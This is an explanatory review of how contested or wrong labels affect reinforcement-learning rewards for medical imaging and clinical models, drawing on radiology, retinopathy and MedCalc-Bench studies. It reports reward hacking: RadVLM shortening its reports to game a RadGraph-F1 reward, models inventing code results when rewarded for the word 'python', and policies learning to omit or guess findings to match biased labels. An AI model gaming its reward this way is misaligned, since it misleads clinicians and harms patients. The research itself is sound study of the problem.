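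| Draft mentions | Labels matched | Extra labels | Missed labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oedema** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Oedema and a small effusion** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **A small effusion** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The most accurate draft loses a third of its reward for mentioning the effusion. If four of eight drafts mention oedema alone and four mention both findings, the average reward is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.17. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 to the drafts that mention the effusion and +1 to the others. Because of that division, a much smaller penalty would have had the same effect, as long as nothing else distinguished the drafts. If the radiologist had reported a normal chest, a draft with the effusion would have scored 0, because "no finding" is one of the 14 labels and the draft would not match it.

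Lu and colleagues also select training images by having the model write ten drafts per image and favouring images on which CheXbert's labels vary most between drafts. Trained on 20% of the data chosen this way, the model did about as well as it did with all the data, although a random 20% came close too. The method could favour images that annotators disagree about, if the model's drafts also differ more on those images. The effect is probably modest, since the image ranked 1,000th out of 270,000 is only about 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as the last one.

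### What radiologists see and what they write down

In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest radiograph studies from the images alone, and another group labeled them from the reports alone. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper.

| Finding | Seen in the image | Found in the report | Both (approximate) |
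|---|---|---|---|
| **Any abnormality** | 728 | 683 | 489 |
| **Enlarged heart** | 121 | 37 | 13 |
| **Consolidation** | 143 | 257 | 91 |
| **Foreign body or device** | 186 | 81 | 80 |

The two groups agreed on whether a study was abnormal in 57% of cases. Given how often each group called a study abnormal, they would have agreed in 58% by chance. The team had picked a difficult set of studies, so agreement should be higher in ordinary collections.

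Two experts who reviewed some of the disagreements attributed most of them to findings that call for no action, and outright mistakes were rare. A radiologist who is asked about pneumonia may not mention a catheter, an unchanged shadow or an elderly patient's worn spine. The image readers also saw nearly every device mentioned in the reports, but the reports omitted more than half of the devices the readers saw. The reports mentioned consolidation far more often than the image readers did.

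Jain and colleagues also found gaps in both directions when they compared the five-radiologist panel's majority labels for the 500 CheXpert test studies with labels from one radiologist who read only the report's "impression", the summary at its end. The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and the report label was negative in 101 of them. In intensive care, where patients have repeated radiographs, radiologists often don't mention a large heart unless something has changed.

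For pleural effusion, omissions like the one in the worked example were the less common kind of disagreement. The panel saw an effusion missing from the report label in 11 studies, but in 65 the label was positive and the panel saw none. The reporting radiologists had earlier images and wrote things like "decreased" or "trace residual" effusion when the fluid was too slight for the panel, which had only the latest image, to identify. A model that sees only that image loses reward in these cases if it says there is no effusion. It can earn more reward by guessing from other signs of illness, such as an intensive care patient's tubes and monitors, but it would then report effusions it can't see.

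Some of the gap comes from how the studies collected their labels. The radiologist who read the CheXpert reports had instructions to mark only the most specific condition, so "lung opacity" stayed blank when the report mentioned oedema. Findings that appeared only in the body of a report also counted as absent. The gap would be smaller for a model trained on the full findings section.

Sorting scans into normal and abnormal seems to be easier for brain MRI. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) describes a project in which neuroradiologists labelled more than 5,000 reports. It concludes that reports alone are very accurate for this sorting, but adds caveats about finer labels. Four neuroradiologists needed more than six months to decide on the categories and the rules for applying them.

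Software can close part of the gap by learning what reports tend to leave out. Jain and colleagues trained a text model to predict from a report the labels an image model would give the radiograph. Its labels matched the image panel's better than a radiologist's labels from the same reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. Most of that gain came from enlargement of the heart and the structures around it, which the labelling rules had hidden. For effusion, the text model did slightly worse than the radiologist when uncertain report labels were resolved in the radiologist's favour. It can learn that patients with oedema often have large hearts, but it can't tell from a report that a particular radiologist overlooked an effusion.

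### Four rewards and one set of reports

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the formula for comparing two reports matters. They trained RadVLM, a model with 8 billion parameters, on more than a million pairs of chest images and text. They then continued with GRPO for 300 steps, each with 512 images and eight drafts per image, and repeated this with four different rewards:

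- BERTScore compares the meanings of words, as a language model encodes them.
- GLEU counts shared word sequences.
- RadGraph-F1 extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, and measures how many the two reports share.
- RadCliQ combines several such measures in a way that tracks radiologists' judgements better than its parts do.

All four metrics compare a draft with the same report on file, and higher scores are better. GREEN, in the table, is a language model that looks for matched findings and clinically significant errors. No version was trained using its scores.

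| Reward used in training | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (before GRPO)** | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| **RadCliQ** | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| **BERTScore** | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| **GLEU** | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| **RadGraph-F1** | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

With RadGraph-F1 as the reward, reports shrank to 93 characters, less than half their previous length. That leaves room for little more than "No focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The RadGraph-F1 score rose by about one point while every other measure fell, which Gundersen and colleagues call strong signs of reward hacking. The other three rewards all produced higher RadGraph-F1 scores than RadGraph-F1 did, but the comparison is not quite fair because the reward used a strict version of the measure and the results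 table used a more lenient one.

The metric caused the short reports, since changing its formula fixed the problem while the reports on file stayed the same in all four runs. The software that reads the reports can also be at fault. In Olatunji's study, an older labelling program found an enlarged heart in 240 reports, while radiologists who read the same set found an enlarged heart in 37 reports.

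The missing effusion is a fault of the reference report. Even a program that compared the two texts perfectly would lower the draft's score for mentioning an effusion that the report omits. One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to ask whether the score would still be wrong if the reference report were complete and correct.

This also limits what the good results in the table can show. GREEN rose under three of the rewards although none of them used it, so those models had not merely exploited one formula. But every measure in the table relies on the same reports, so if a model learns not to mention enlarged hearts because the hospital's radiologists don't, all its scores can rise together. Training with RadCliQ as the reward shortened the average report by 36 characters, and some of the lost statements may have been true. Gundersen and colleagues did correct one known fault in their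 test set's reference reports by removing comparisons with earlier images that the model never saw.

### Letting the user choose between misses and false alarms

A single F1 reward fixes how readily the model mentions a doubtful finding. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, leave this to the user. Their reward for clinical content is

$$R(\lambda) = \lambda \cdot \text{precision} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{recall}$$

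where both are calculated from the 14 labels, with the report on file as the reference standard. During training, the program draws a new $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each example and gives it to the model along with the image. The model thus learns to write differently at different settings. Afterwards a user can ask for a low $\lambda$ when screening, where a miss is costly, or a high one to confirm a diagnosis.

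On MIMIC-CXR, precision rose and recall fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased. F1 was highest, at 0.571, when $\lambda$ was 0.3, with precision of 0.505 and recall of 0.656. The best earlier method in the comparison had an F1 of 0.505, with higher precision (0.549) but much lower recall (0.468). With $\lambda$ at 0.3, about half of the positive labels in the model's reports were absent from the reports on file. Some were surely false alarms and others may have been findings that the radiologist saw and left out, but both count as errors in the score.

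In the effusion case, the draft with both findings has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its reward is $1 - 0.5\lambda$. The draft with oedema alone always gets a reward of 1. Including the effusion does not lower the reward at $\lambda = 0$, but it does not raise the reward at any setting.

The model writes its draft without knowing what the radiologist wrote. Suppose that for images like this one, a share $q$ of the reports mention an effusion, and all of them mention oedema. The average rewards are

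$$\text{mention the effusion: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-q) \qquad \text{leave it out: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)q$$

and mentioning it is better whenever $q > \lambda$. The setting is therefore a threshold on how likely a radiologist is to write the finding down, which can be very different from how likely the finding is to be there. In the CheXpert comparison, about a third of the enlarged hearts that the panel saw were in the reports or left uncertain there. If MIMIC-CXR's reports had the same habit, a model that was certain of an enlarged heart would on average mention it at $\lambda = 0.3$ and omit it at 0.5. With the 11% in Olatunji's data, it would omit the heart even at 0.3.

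This settles part of a disagreement about thresholds, such as where mild oedema begins. A hospital can reasonably decide for itself how much a missed case of early heart failure matters, and an open setting is better than one that a developer has hidden in the training data.

But the method doesn't define mild oedema, and it shifts all 14 labels at once. A doctor who wants to hear about every possible pneumothorax would also get more doubtful fractures and more slightly enlarged hearts. Lowering $\lambda$ adds both findings that the model detected with low confidence and clear findings that it rated as minor. A reader can't tell them apart unless the report expresses doubt, which the reward does little to encourage. Chen and colleagues count uncertain findings as positive, so "possible oedema" and "oedema" receive the same clinical reward.

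The paper's examples include a disagreement over when to call a heart enlarged. The radiologist had written that an enlarged heart was stable. An older model called the heart's size "borderline" and the new one called it enlarged, which the paper presents as an improvement. In a study of another model, Flamingo-CXR, the radiologist had reported an enlarged heart, the model called it "top normal", and the researchers credited the model with correcting the radiologist. Both assessments may be right for the patients concerned. But if Flamingo-CXR had been rewarded only for matching the report, it would have lost reward for its answer.

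### Radiologists judging the same generated report

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) asked 16 radiologists in India to judge reports by their model, Flamingo-CXR, directly. Two radiologists reviewed each case, with 304 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from hospitals in India. Each radiologist saw the image with the model's report and the original one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal.

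Radiologists rated the model's report at least as good as the original in 43% of judgements on the American cases and 60% on the Indian cases. The headline result was higher, at over 60% of cases in both collections, because a case counted in the model's favour if at least one of the two radiologists rated the model's report that well.

The reported shares give a rough estimate of how often the two radiologists disagreed. In about 65% of the American cases, at least one of them accepted the model's report as equal or better. If 43% of all judgements were favourable, then both accepted it in about 21% of cases and they split in about 44%. Two people who each accepted 43% of reports at random would have split in 49% of cases. The model's pass rate on the American cases is therefore about 65% if one approval is enough and about 21% if both radiologists must approve. Agreement was better on normal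 radiographs from India, where both radiologists rated the model's report at least as good in 77% of cases.

In a separate task, the radiologists looked for errors in single reports, again without knowing who had written them. They flagged at least one error in more than 10% of the original reports on abnormal cases. The figure is much higher in the published version of the study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), where the panel judged that nearly 39% of the human-written reports contained a clinically significant error. In 24.8% of the inpatient and outpatient cases both reports contained such an error, in 14.0% only the radiologist's did, and in 22.8% only the model's did. The estimate may depend heavily on how many people check a report and how their objections are combined.

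A reference-based reward treats reports like these as correct. However, not every flagged passage is a mistake. The original radiologists had the patient's history and earlier images, which the raters lacked. A rater who sees one radiograph can't confirm that an effusion has shrunk, and the category "incorrect finding" included such statements.

Tanno and colleagues also had radiologists correct the model's reports and asked others to compare the corrected reports with the original human-written ones. Among cases with at least one correction, the share in which at least one rater found the model's report equal or better rose after correction from 63% to 80% in the Indian collection and from 54% to 66% in the American one. In the remaining 20% and 34%, both raters still preferred the original. Some of the edits were clumsy, such as a sentence cut down to "Cardiomegaly", and some reflected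 one radiologist's opinion that the two raters did not share. A developer who paid for one correction per draft and trained on the results would replace one radiologist's reading with another's.

Newer systems do better, but how they compare with radiologists still depends on the measure. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable under a standard criterion, similar to the rate for radiologists' reports. Fewer AI reports than radiologists' reports were acceptable without revision. The AI reports were also more sensitive but less specific for abnormalities that need referral.

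### Who checks the medical judges

Developers who use models to judge medical answers check the models' judgments against people's. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests such judges on 1,026 medical images and questions, each with two answers from different models. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and creativity. A majority vote settled uncertain cases.

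To check the labels, the team took 84 of the uncertain cases and reported that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every one. Three people choosing between two options will always produce a majority, even by tossing coins. Full agreement is more informative, since coin tosses would produce it only a quarter of the time, and the team says the doctors reached it on most criteria. But a judge taking the test gets the same credit for matching a two-to-one vote as a unanimous one. Open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters matched the doctors on about 51% to 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Without the individual votes, nobody can tell how well a fourth doctor would have done. The images also include radiology and tissue slides, which general practitioners don't normally interpret.

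*MedAD-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did more to check its judge before using it as a reward. The model being trained answers multiple-choice questions about medical images and explains its reasoning. The judge, a small medical model (MedGemma-4B), looks at the image and gives five yes-or-no verdicts on the reasoning, such as whether the image supports it and whether it contains invented findings. Annotators with medical backgrounds labelled 3,000 explanations on the same five points, and the team used 2,000 of these to improve the judge's instructions. On the 1,000 held out, the judge's agreement with the annotators rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, and kappa from 0.66 to 0.91.

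The paper does not report how many people labelled each of these explanations or how they settled disagreements. It does for another set of 1,000 written explanations, which were used as training examples. Two annotators independently reviewed each of those, with an average agreement of 93.6% and a kappa of 0.82, and a senior expert settled every disagreement. The annotators agreed least, at 91.2%, on whether the image supported the reasoning. On the same question, the judge matched the human labels for the first set 95.8% of the time. This does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because the two sets differ. The first set may have been easier to assess, or the judge's revised instructions may fit the habits of one group of annotators.

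In either case the annotators assessed only the reasoning. The correct answers came from the labels of 16 public datasets and stayed fixed. When reviewers rejected a training explanation, they corrected it or had a model write another until one passed. Of the 130,146 explanations, 29% needed at least one new attempt. If a dataset's label was wrong, this process would continue until it produced a convincing argument for the wrong answer. The reward also treats these labels as correct. A third of it is for correct formatting, a third is for matching the stored answer, and the judge controls the last third, which the policy gets only if its answer matches. A policy that reads the image correctly and contradicts a wrong label can therefore earn at most the third for formatting.

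## Training on original and on corrected labels

A developer can measure how much wrong labels harm a finished model by training one copy on the original labels and another on corrected ones, then testing both against better evidence. Few teams have done this. A well-known study of retinal photographs improved its labels and its model at the same time, so the effect of the labels is hard to isolate. A cleaner experiment used written patient notes instead of images.

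### Adjudicated grades for retinal photographs

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can do to the retina, as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retinal specialists grade 1,813 photographs independently and then discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

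In their first grades, the specialists each identified only 74% to 82% of the images that the consensus rated as showing moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of at least 99%. A majority vote of the three identified 88%, missing 25 of the 210 images, 22 of which it had graded as showing no disease. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, since each of them helped to decide the consensus.

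Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel also graded the photographs. Their majority grade differed from the panel's consensus on 193 images, and a retinal specialist assigned a likely reason for each difference.

| Likely reason | Images | Consensus was higher | Consensus was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed microaneurysm** | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| **Artefact or real lesion** | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| **Haemorrhage or microaneurysm** | 30 | 16 | 14 |
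| **Extent of the lesions** | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| **Haemorrhage or not** | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| **Other** | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The ophthalmologists mostly graded too low when they missed a microaneurysm and too high when they took an artefact for disease. Many artefacts came from dust or flaws on a camera lens. These can leave the same spot in many photographs, so a grader can repeat the same mistake.

Krause and colleagues also trained a new grading model on more than 1.6 million images with their existing, unadjudicated grades. The team adjudicated another 3,737 images and used them only for tuning, which means choosing between versions of the model. The AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one.

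| Scored against | Earlier model | Earlier model, larger images | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists' consensus** | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| **Specialists' majority vote** | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement, but their experiment can't show this. Larger images alone account for 0.018 of the 0.044 rise. The new model also had more training data and a newer network architecture, and it predicted a five-step grade instead of a yes-or-no answer. They did not tune a second version on unadjudicated grades, which would have isolated the effect of the labels.

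Adjudication may still have helped by changing which design looked best. Larger images raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 when measured against the majority vote. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in an image 299 pixels wide, and about seven pixels in one 779 pixels wide. If the majority missed a microaneurysm, a model that detects it is scored as wrong, so a team with only majority labels might have kept the smaller images. Krause and colleagues leave to future work whether adjudicated grades would also make better training labels.

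### Overlooked lesions and redrawn boundaries

During adjudication, the specialists found that the standard definitions did not clearly separate some grades. They agreed on more precise definitions, which settled many of their disagreements, and said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Some of the "errors" in their first grades were therefore departures from definitions the panel wrote later.

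The changes in grade roughly indicate how much of this was perception. Adjudication changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images and raised it on 97. On 80 of the 97, the majority had seen no disease. The step from "none" to any other grade depends on whether a lesion is there, so most of these changes probably came from lesions that at least two specialists had overlooked or dismissed. The panel may well have moved closer to the ground truth on these images, although it had no other kind of eye scan to confirm the lesions.

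The boundary between moderate and severe disease is more of a convention. The specialists debated which grade to give an image with many haemorrhages, and 13 images moved from moderate to severe. A second panel could count the same haemorrhages and reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

The rule for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is a convention. The photographs don't show the swelling well, so the team used hard exudates (yellowish deposits) near the centre as a sign of it. A deposit counted if it lay within two disc diameters of the centre in the tuning set, but within one in the validation set. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. An eye with a single deposit 1.5 disc diameters from the centre would be positive in the tuning set and negative in the validation set, even if everyone agreed where the deposit was.

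### Two copies of one model

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that the retinal study lacks. It uses MedCalc-Bench, a public collection of about 11,000 patient notes, each with a question whose answer is a medical score. For the original answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and a script calculated the score.

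Both steps introduced errors. One note gives a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL and no albumin level, but the stored data list 17.1 as the albumin, which is physiologically impossible. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one item twice. A script error like this can make the answer wrong for every question that uses the script, instead of just one as with a misread number.

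The relabelling began with an audit in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test answers five times, with access to the facts and formula behind it. The team flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) that at least four of the checks rejected. The same model then recomputed the scores from the note and question alone. It could search the web, run code or answer "unknown". The team kept a new label if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close.

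The relabeling produced new labels for 887 test questions and 4,593 training questions. In the test set, 220 new labels differed from the originals by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown". Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the 1,047 original test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They suspect the true share is higher, because the runs did not agree on the other 160 questions.

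Doctors' time was the scarcest resource, so the team ranked the questions by how far the two labels differed and drew 50 from the ranked list. One of three physicians recomputed the answer to each, usually without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 74% of these questions, compared with 20% for the original labels. Some of the flagged original labels were therefore acceptable, so the 27% is better read as an estimate than as a strict minimum.

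The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO. Nine-tenths of the reward was for an answer within 5% of the stored label, and the rest was for correct formatting. The two runs used the same questions in the same order and differed only in the labels.

| Test | Questions | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graded by physicians' answers** | 50 | 38.4% | 51.9% |
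| **Graded by the new labels** | 887 | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had started at 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. The copy trained on new labels led by about one point on three other tests: a set of medical exam questions and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench. The design leaves little doubt that the labels changed what the model learned, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

The 13.5-point gap on the physicians' cases amounts to about seven of the 50 questions. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which evidently reflects variation between versions of the model saved late in training. The interval is too narrow to account for the choice of cases, since a different sample of 50 could easily shift each score by several points. The team also picked cases where the labels differed most, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary questions. Only one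 physician answered each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have given a different answer.

The larger test has a different weakness, since its answers came from the same procedure as one copy's training labels. If all five Gemini runs misread a scoring rule in the same way, the copy trained on the new labels could learn the mistake and be marked correct for repeating it. That copy could also learn to answer "unknown", which training on the original labels never rewarded. The 66 "unknown" labels make up 7.4% of the 887, so learning to abstain could account for up to 7.4 points of the nearly nine-point gap. Abstaining is correct when a note lacks the necessary data, but it is a different skill from calculating a score.

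As with retinopathy, some of the corrections were choices between conventions. Many notes describe several weeks of illness, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Older American guidance multiplies high doses of methadone by 12 to get the equivalent dose of morphine, while the current guideline multiplies by 4.7. A patient who takes 80 mg of methadone a day is on the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some US states still follow the older rule, so a model trained on either answer has learned one authority's rule.

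The experiment also used text, where a doctor can check every number against the note. Radiologists who disagree about a faint shadow may still disagree after looking at the same image again, so the "corrected" labels could also be contested.

### Random and systematic errors

With more than a quarter of the labels in doubt, a gap of only nine points suggests some tolerance of bad labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically why training can tolerate random errors. They compare how often right and wrong answers earn a reward:

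$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

An answer's advantage is its reward after GRPO has rescaled it within the group. In an idealised version of this training, with $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by

$$E[A \mid \text{right}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

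Suppose a policy answers "nodule" or "no nodule" and is right half of the time. With perfect labels, $J$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the difference is 2. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, right answers get a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. $J$ falls to 0.6 and the difference to 1.2. Training still moves towards the right answer, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, training moves towards neither answer, and if $J$ is negative, it moves towards the wrong one. Rad and colleagues found the same reversal in experiments with a model that writes Python code.

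This reasoning works for the whole collection only if the errors don't depend on anything the model can detect, and human errors often do. Suppose small pneumothoraces make up 5% of a collection, readers miss 70% of them, and every other label is right. Only 3.5% of the labels are wrong, and $J$ over the whole collection is 0.93. But on the small pneumothoraces, "present" is rewarded 30% of the time and "absent" 70%, so $J$ is −0.4. A model that can distinguish these images will learn to call them normal, and more images labelled in the same way will reinforce this. Correcting this 3.5% could therefore help more than removing a much larger number of random errors.

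Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums, where a program can always compute the true answer. Making the reward wrong at random, even for half of the right answers, slowed training but left the final accuracy about the same. Rejecting right answers written in a common format also only delayed training, because the models learned to write them differently.

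Rewarding wrong answers that shared a particular feature was more harmful. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned a reward, the models added the word and kept doing the sums, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code with invented results and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Another test rewarded answers close to the true value. Rewarding them on only one side of that value led to worse results than rewarding them on both sides, even though fewer wrong answers qualified at first. Graders with a low threshold also err mostly in one direction, so their labels might do more harm than their error rate suggests. However, Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

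Some systematic errors do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that accept some faulty programs. These tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the policy can find and repeat wrongly rewarded answers. A policy can easily exploit a reader's habit of missing small pneumothoraces, because it only has to say "absent".

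They also warn that random errors can do harm. Training usually has a fixed length, so errors that slow learning can also lower the final score. In the Python experiments, final scores were 14.6 to 16.0 with a $J$ of 0.3, compared with 20.8 for a correct reward. Their evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

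The closest parallel to the MedCalc-Bench experiment concerns human errors. Zhu and Kang (2026, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) took 600 training examples in which annotators had translated questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and together they changed 372 examples. The team trained five models on each version, the largest with 685 billion parameters, and tested them on questions with corrected answers. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected labels. This supports the MedCalc-Bench result with larger models and with corrections that people had checked one by one. A training method designed to compensate for random errors gave no consistent improvement.

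Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier work found wrong labels almost harmless. One study trained a model on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems, but at least 16% of those answers were right. After the team removed them, a model trained only on wrong labels scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct labels. The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so it could earn rewards by repeating them. Training on random numbers as labels did even more harm and left the model worse than before training. The tolerance of random errors that Rad and colleagues describe requires enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

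### Wrong labels on images

In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) added wrong labels to image tasks. In the main task, a model had to point to an item on a screenshot, such as a button, and earned a reward if the point fell inside the box stored as that item's location. The team moved some of the boxes in the 500 training examples at random to a different part of the screen. The table shows accuracy on 500 other examples with correct boxes.

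| Model | Before training | 50% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B** | 70.6% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| **InternVL-3.5-2B** | 48.6% | 56.8% | 63.2% | 66.8% |
| **Qwen2-VL-7B** | 37.2% | 61.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| **Qwen2-VL-2B** | 11.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 55.2% |

With half of the labels wrong, the first model ended six points below the version trained on correct labels. Xu and colleagues therefore describe GRPO as moderately robust, but correct labels had improved that model by only 11.6 points, so it lost about half of the possible gain. The other three models lost between 37% and 55% of theirs. With 20% of the labels wrong, the four models kept 80% to 97% of the gain, which fits the idea that training can tolerate a moderate number of random errors.

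They suggest that many wrong labels automatically have no effect on GRPO training. If the stored label is wrong and every attempt at the question gives the right answer, they all earn zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

This protection is weaker for the labels that radiologists dispute. In another of the team's tasks, the model had to name a pet's breed from 37 options, and the bad labels were wrong breeds chosen at random. If six of eight attempts name the right breed and the other two name the same wrong one, a random wrong label has a 1 in 36 chance of matching those two. Otherwise, all eight earn no reward. On a yes-or-no question about a pneumothorax, a wrong label always matches the wrong attempts, so with the same split the two wrong answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six right ones about −0.6. The protection also depends on the model being sure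 of the right answer, which is less likely on an image that divides experts.

Even the breed labels would do more harm if the mistakes had come from human annotators. Annotators confuse breeds that look alike, and a model may well confuse the same ones, so the wrong label would match the model's own wrong guess much more often than one time in 36. Xu and colleagues did not test errors of this kind.

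*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) trained a small model to label chest radiographs, rewarding it for matching the labels in CheXpert. This raised the average F1 on CheXpert's own test images from 0.282 to 0.346, but the improvement did not seem to transfer to data that other institutions had labelled in their own way. The model may have learned CheXpert's labelling conventions along with the signs of disease, though differences in patients or equipment could also explain the result. The study did not train a second copy of the model on corrected labels for comparison.

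No controlled experiment with contested image labels seems to exist yet. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on single readers' labels and another on adjudicated labels for the same images, then score both against CT or pathology. A third copy, trained on the adjudicated labels with as many random errors added as the readers made, would show whether the pattern of the readers' errors makes them more harmful than the same number of random ones.

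## Ways to treat contested labels, compared

No experiment has shown which treatment of contested image labels produces the best model, so developers have to choose based on each treatment's assumptions about the annotators and the image.

| Treatment | What it assumes | What it costs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | Most readers notice the finding and name it correctly | At least three readings per image | Drops findings that only one reader noticed |
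| **Maximum-sensitivity vote** | Readers miss findings but rarely imagine them | At least two readings per image | Adds false alarms, especially for rare or borderline findings |
| **Adjudication** | Readers change their answers because of the image, not the group | Up to nine readings per image in Duggan's study | Two panels can settle one image in opposite ways |
| **Written threshold** | Readers see the same thing and differ only on where to draw the line | Drafting and testing a definition | Does nothing for overlooked findings, and the line may be arbitrary |
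| **Outside evidence** | The other test is more accurate and shows the same condition | Scans, biopsies or months of follow-up | Covers only some patients, and may reveal findings that the image can't show |
| **Kept vote distribution** | The split reflects real doubt | Several readings per image | Stores oversights as if they were opinions |
| **Credit for "cannot tell"** | The policy can recognise when the evidence is missing | Tuning the credit and the penalty for errors | The policy may refuse too often |
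| **Removing the item** | The model can do without contested images | Lost data | Leaves the policy unprepared for such images |

Outside evidence, such as a CT scan or biopsy, comes closest to the ground truth, but it rarely covers a whole dataset. Doctors order a CT scan when something worries them, so patients who have one differ from the rest. Someone also has to interpret a biopsy, and interpretations can differ. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa for agreement on the tissue was only about 0.5.

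For most projects, outside evidence is therefore more useful for checking a sample of labels than for supplying all of them. If CT scans reveal no missed nodules in a random sample of 300 images that every reader called clear, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such images have a missed nodule.

Removing contested images takes little work, and it makes sense for a test that needs clear answers. But if they are removed from training data, the policy is not exposed to such images until it is in use. A small panel will also miss some of them. If 20% of radiologists would disagree with the usual reading of an image, three readers will still all agree about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), and the image then stays in the data as a certain case.

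### Finding out why readers disagree

A developer can often tell why readers disagree from where they mark the image, what they write, how they answer when they read the image again and how their discussion ends. For example, if two readers mark the same patch but name it differently, they disagree about classification.

Misses are harder to distinguish from differences in threshold. Suppose two readers disagree about oedema on 34 images. If each said "present" on 17, the disagreements look more like scattered oversights. If Reader A said "present" on 30 and Reader B on four, A probably has a lower threshold, but B might also be less observant. To check, the developer should show both readers some of the images again a few weeks later, without their earlier answers. A reader with a high threshold will probably say "absent" again and may mention the same faint lines in a comment, while a reader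 who overlooked something will sometimes find it the second time.

Duggan and colleagues found that, in discussion, disputes about thresholds tended to outlast disputes about missed findings. Disputes about nodules that continued past the first round often ended in "hedge", which suggests that the radiograph didn't contain enough information to settle them. Each round took place after a delay, so it also served as a second reading. However, readers could see their earlier labels, so these rounds can't replace blind repeat readings.

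None of these records show errors that annotators share. Only a check against other evidence, such as the sample of 300 clear images, can reveal them.

A developer could identify the causes of a few hundred disputes per finding in this way and use the results to choose how to handle the rest. Disputes about nodules would need sorting image by image, because no single cause predominates.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

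Adding readers reduces missed findings. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle fracture, the chance that at least one reports it is 78% with three readers and 92% with five. But if each reader also raises a false alarm on 2% of clear images, the share of clear images with at least one false alarm rises from 6% to nearly 10%. To filter out false alarms, a developer could show each mark to the other readers and ask only whether a fracture is there. Duggan's readers quickly accepted real fractures that a colleague pointed out, so this short check might replace most of the discussion. Readers would still feel some pressure to agree, though.

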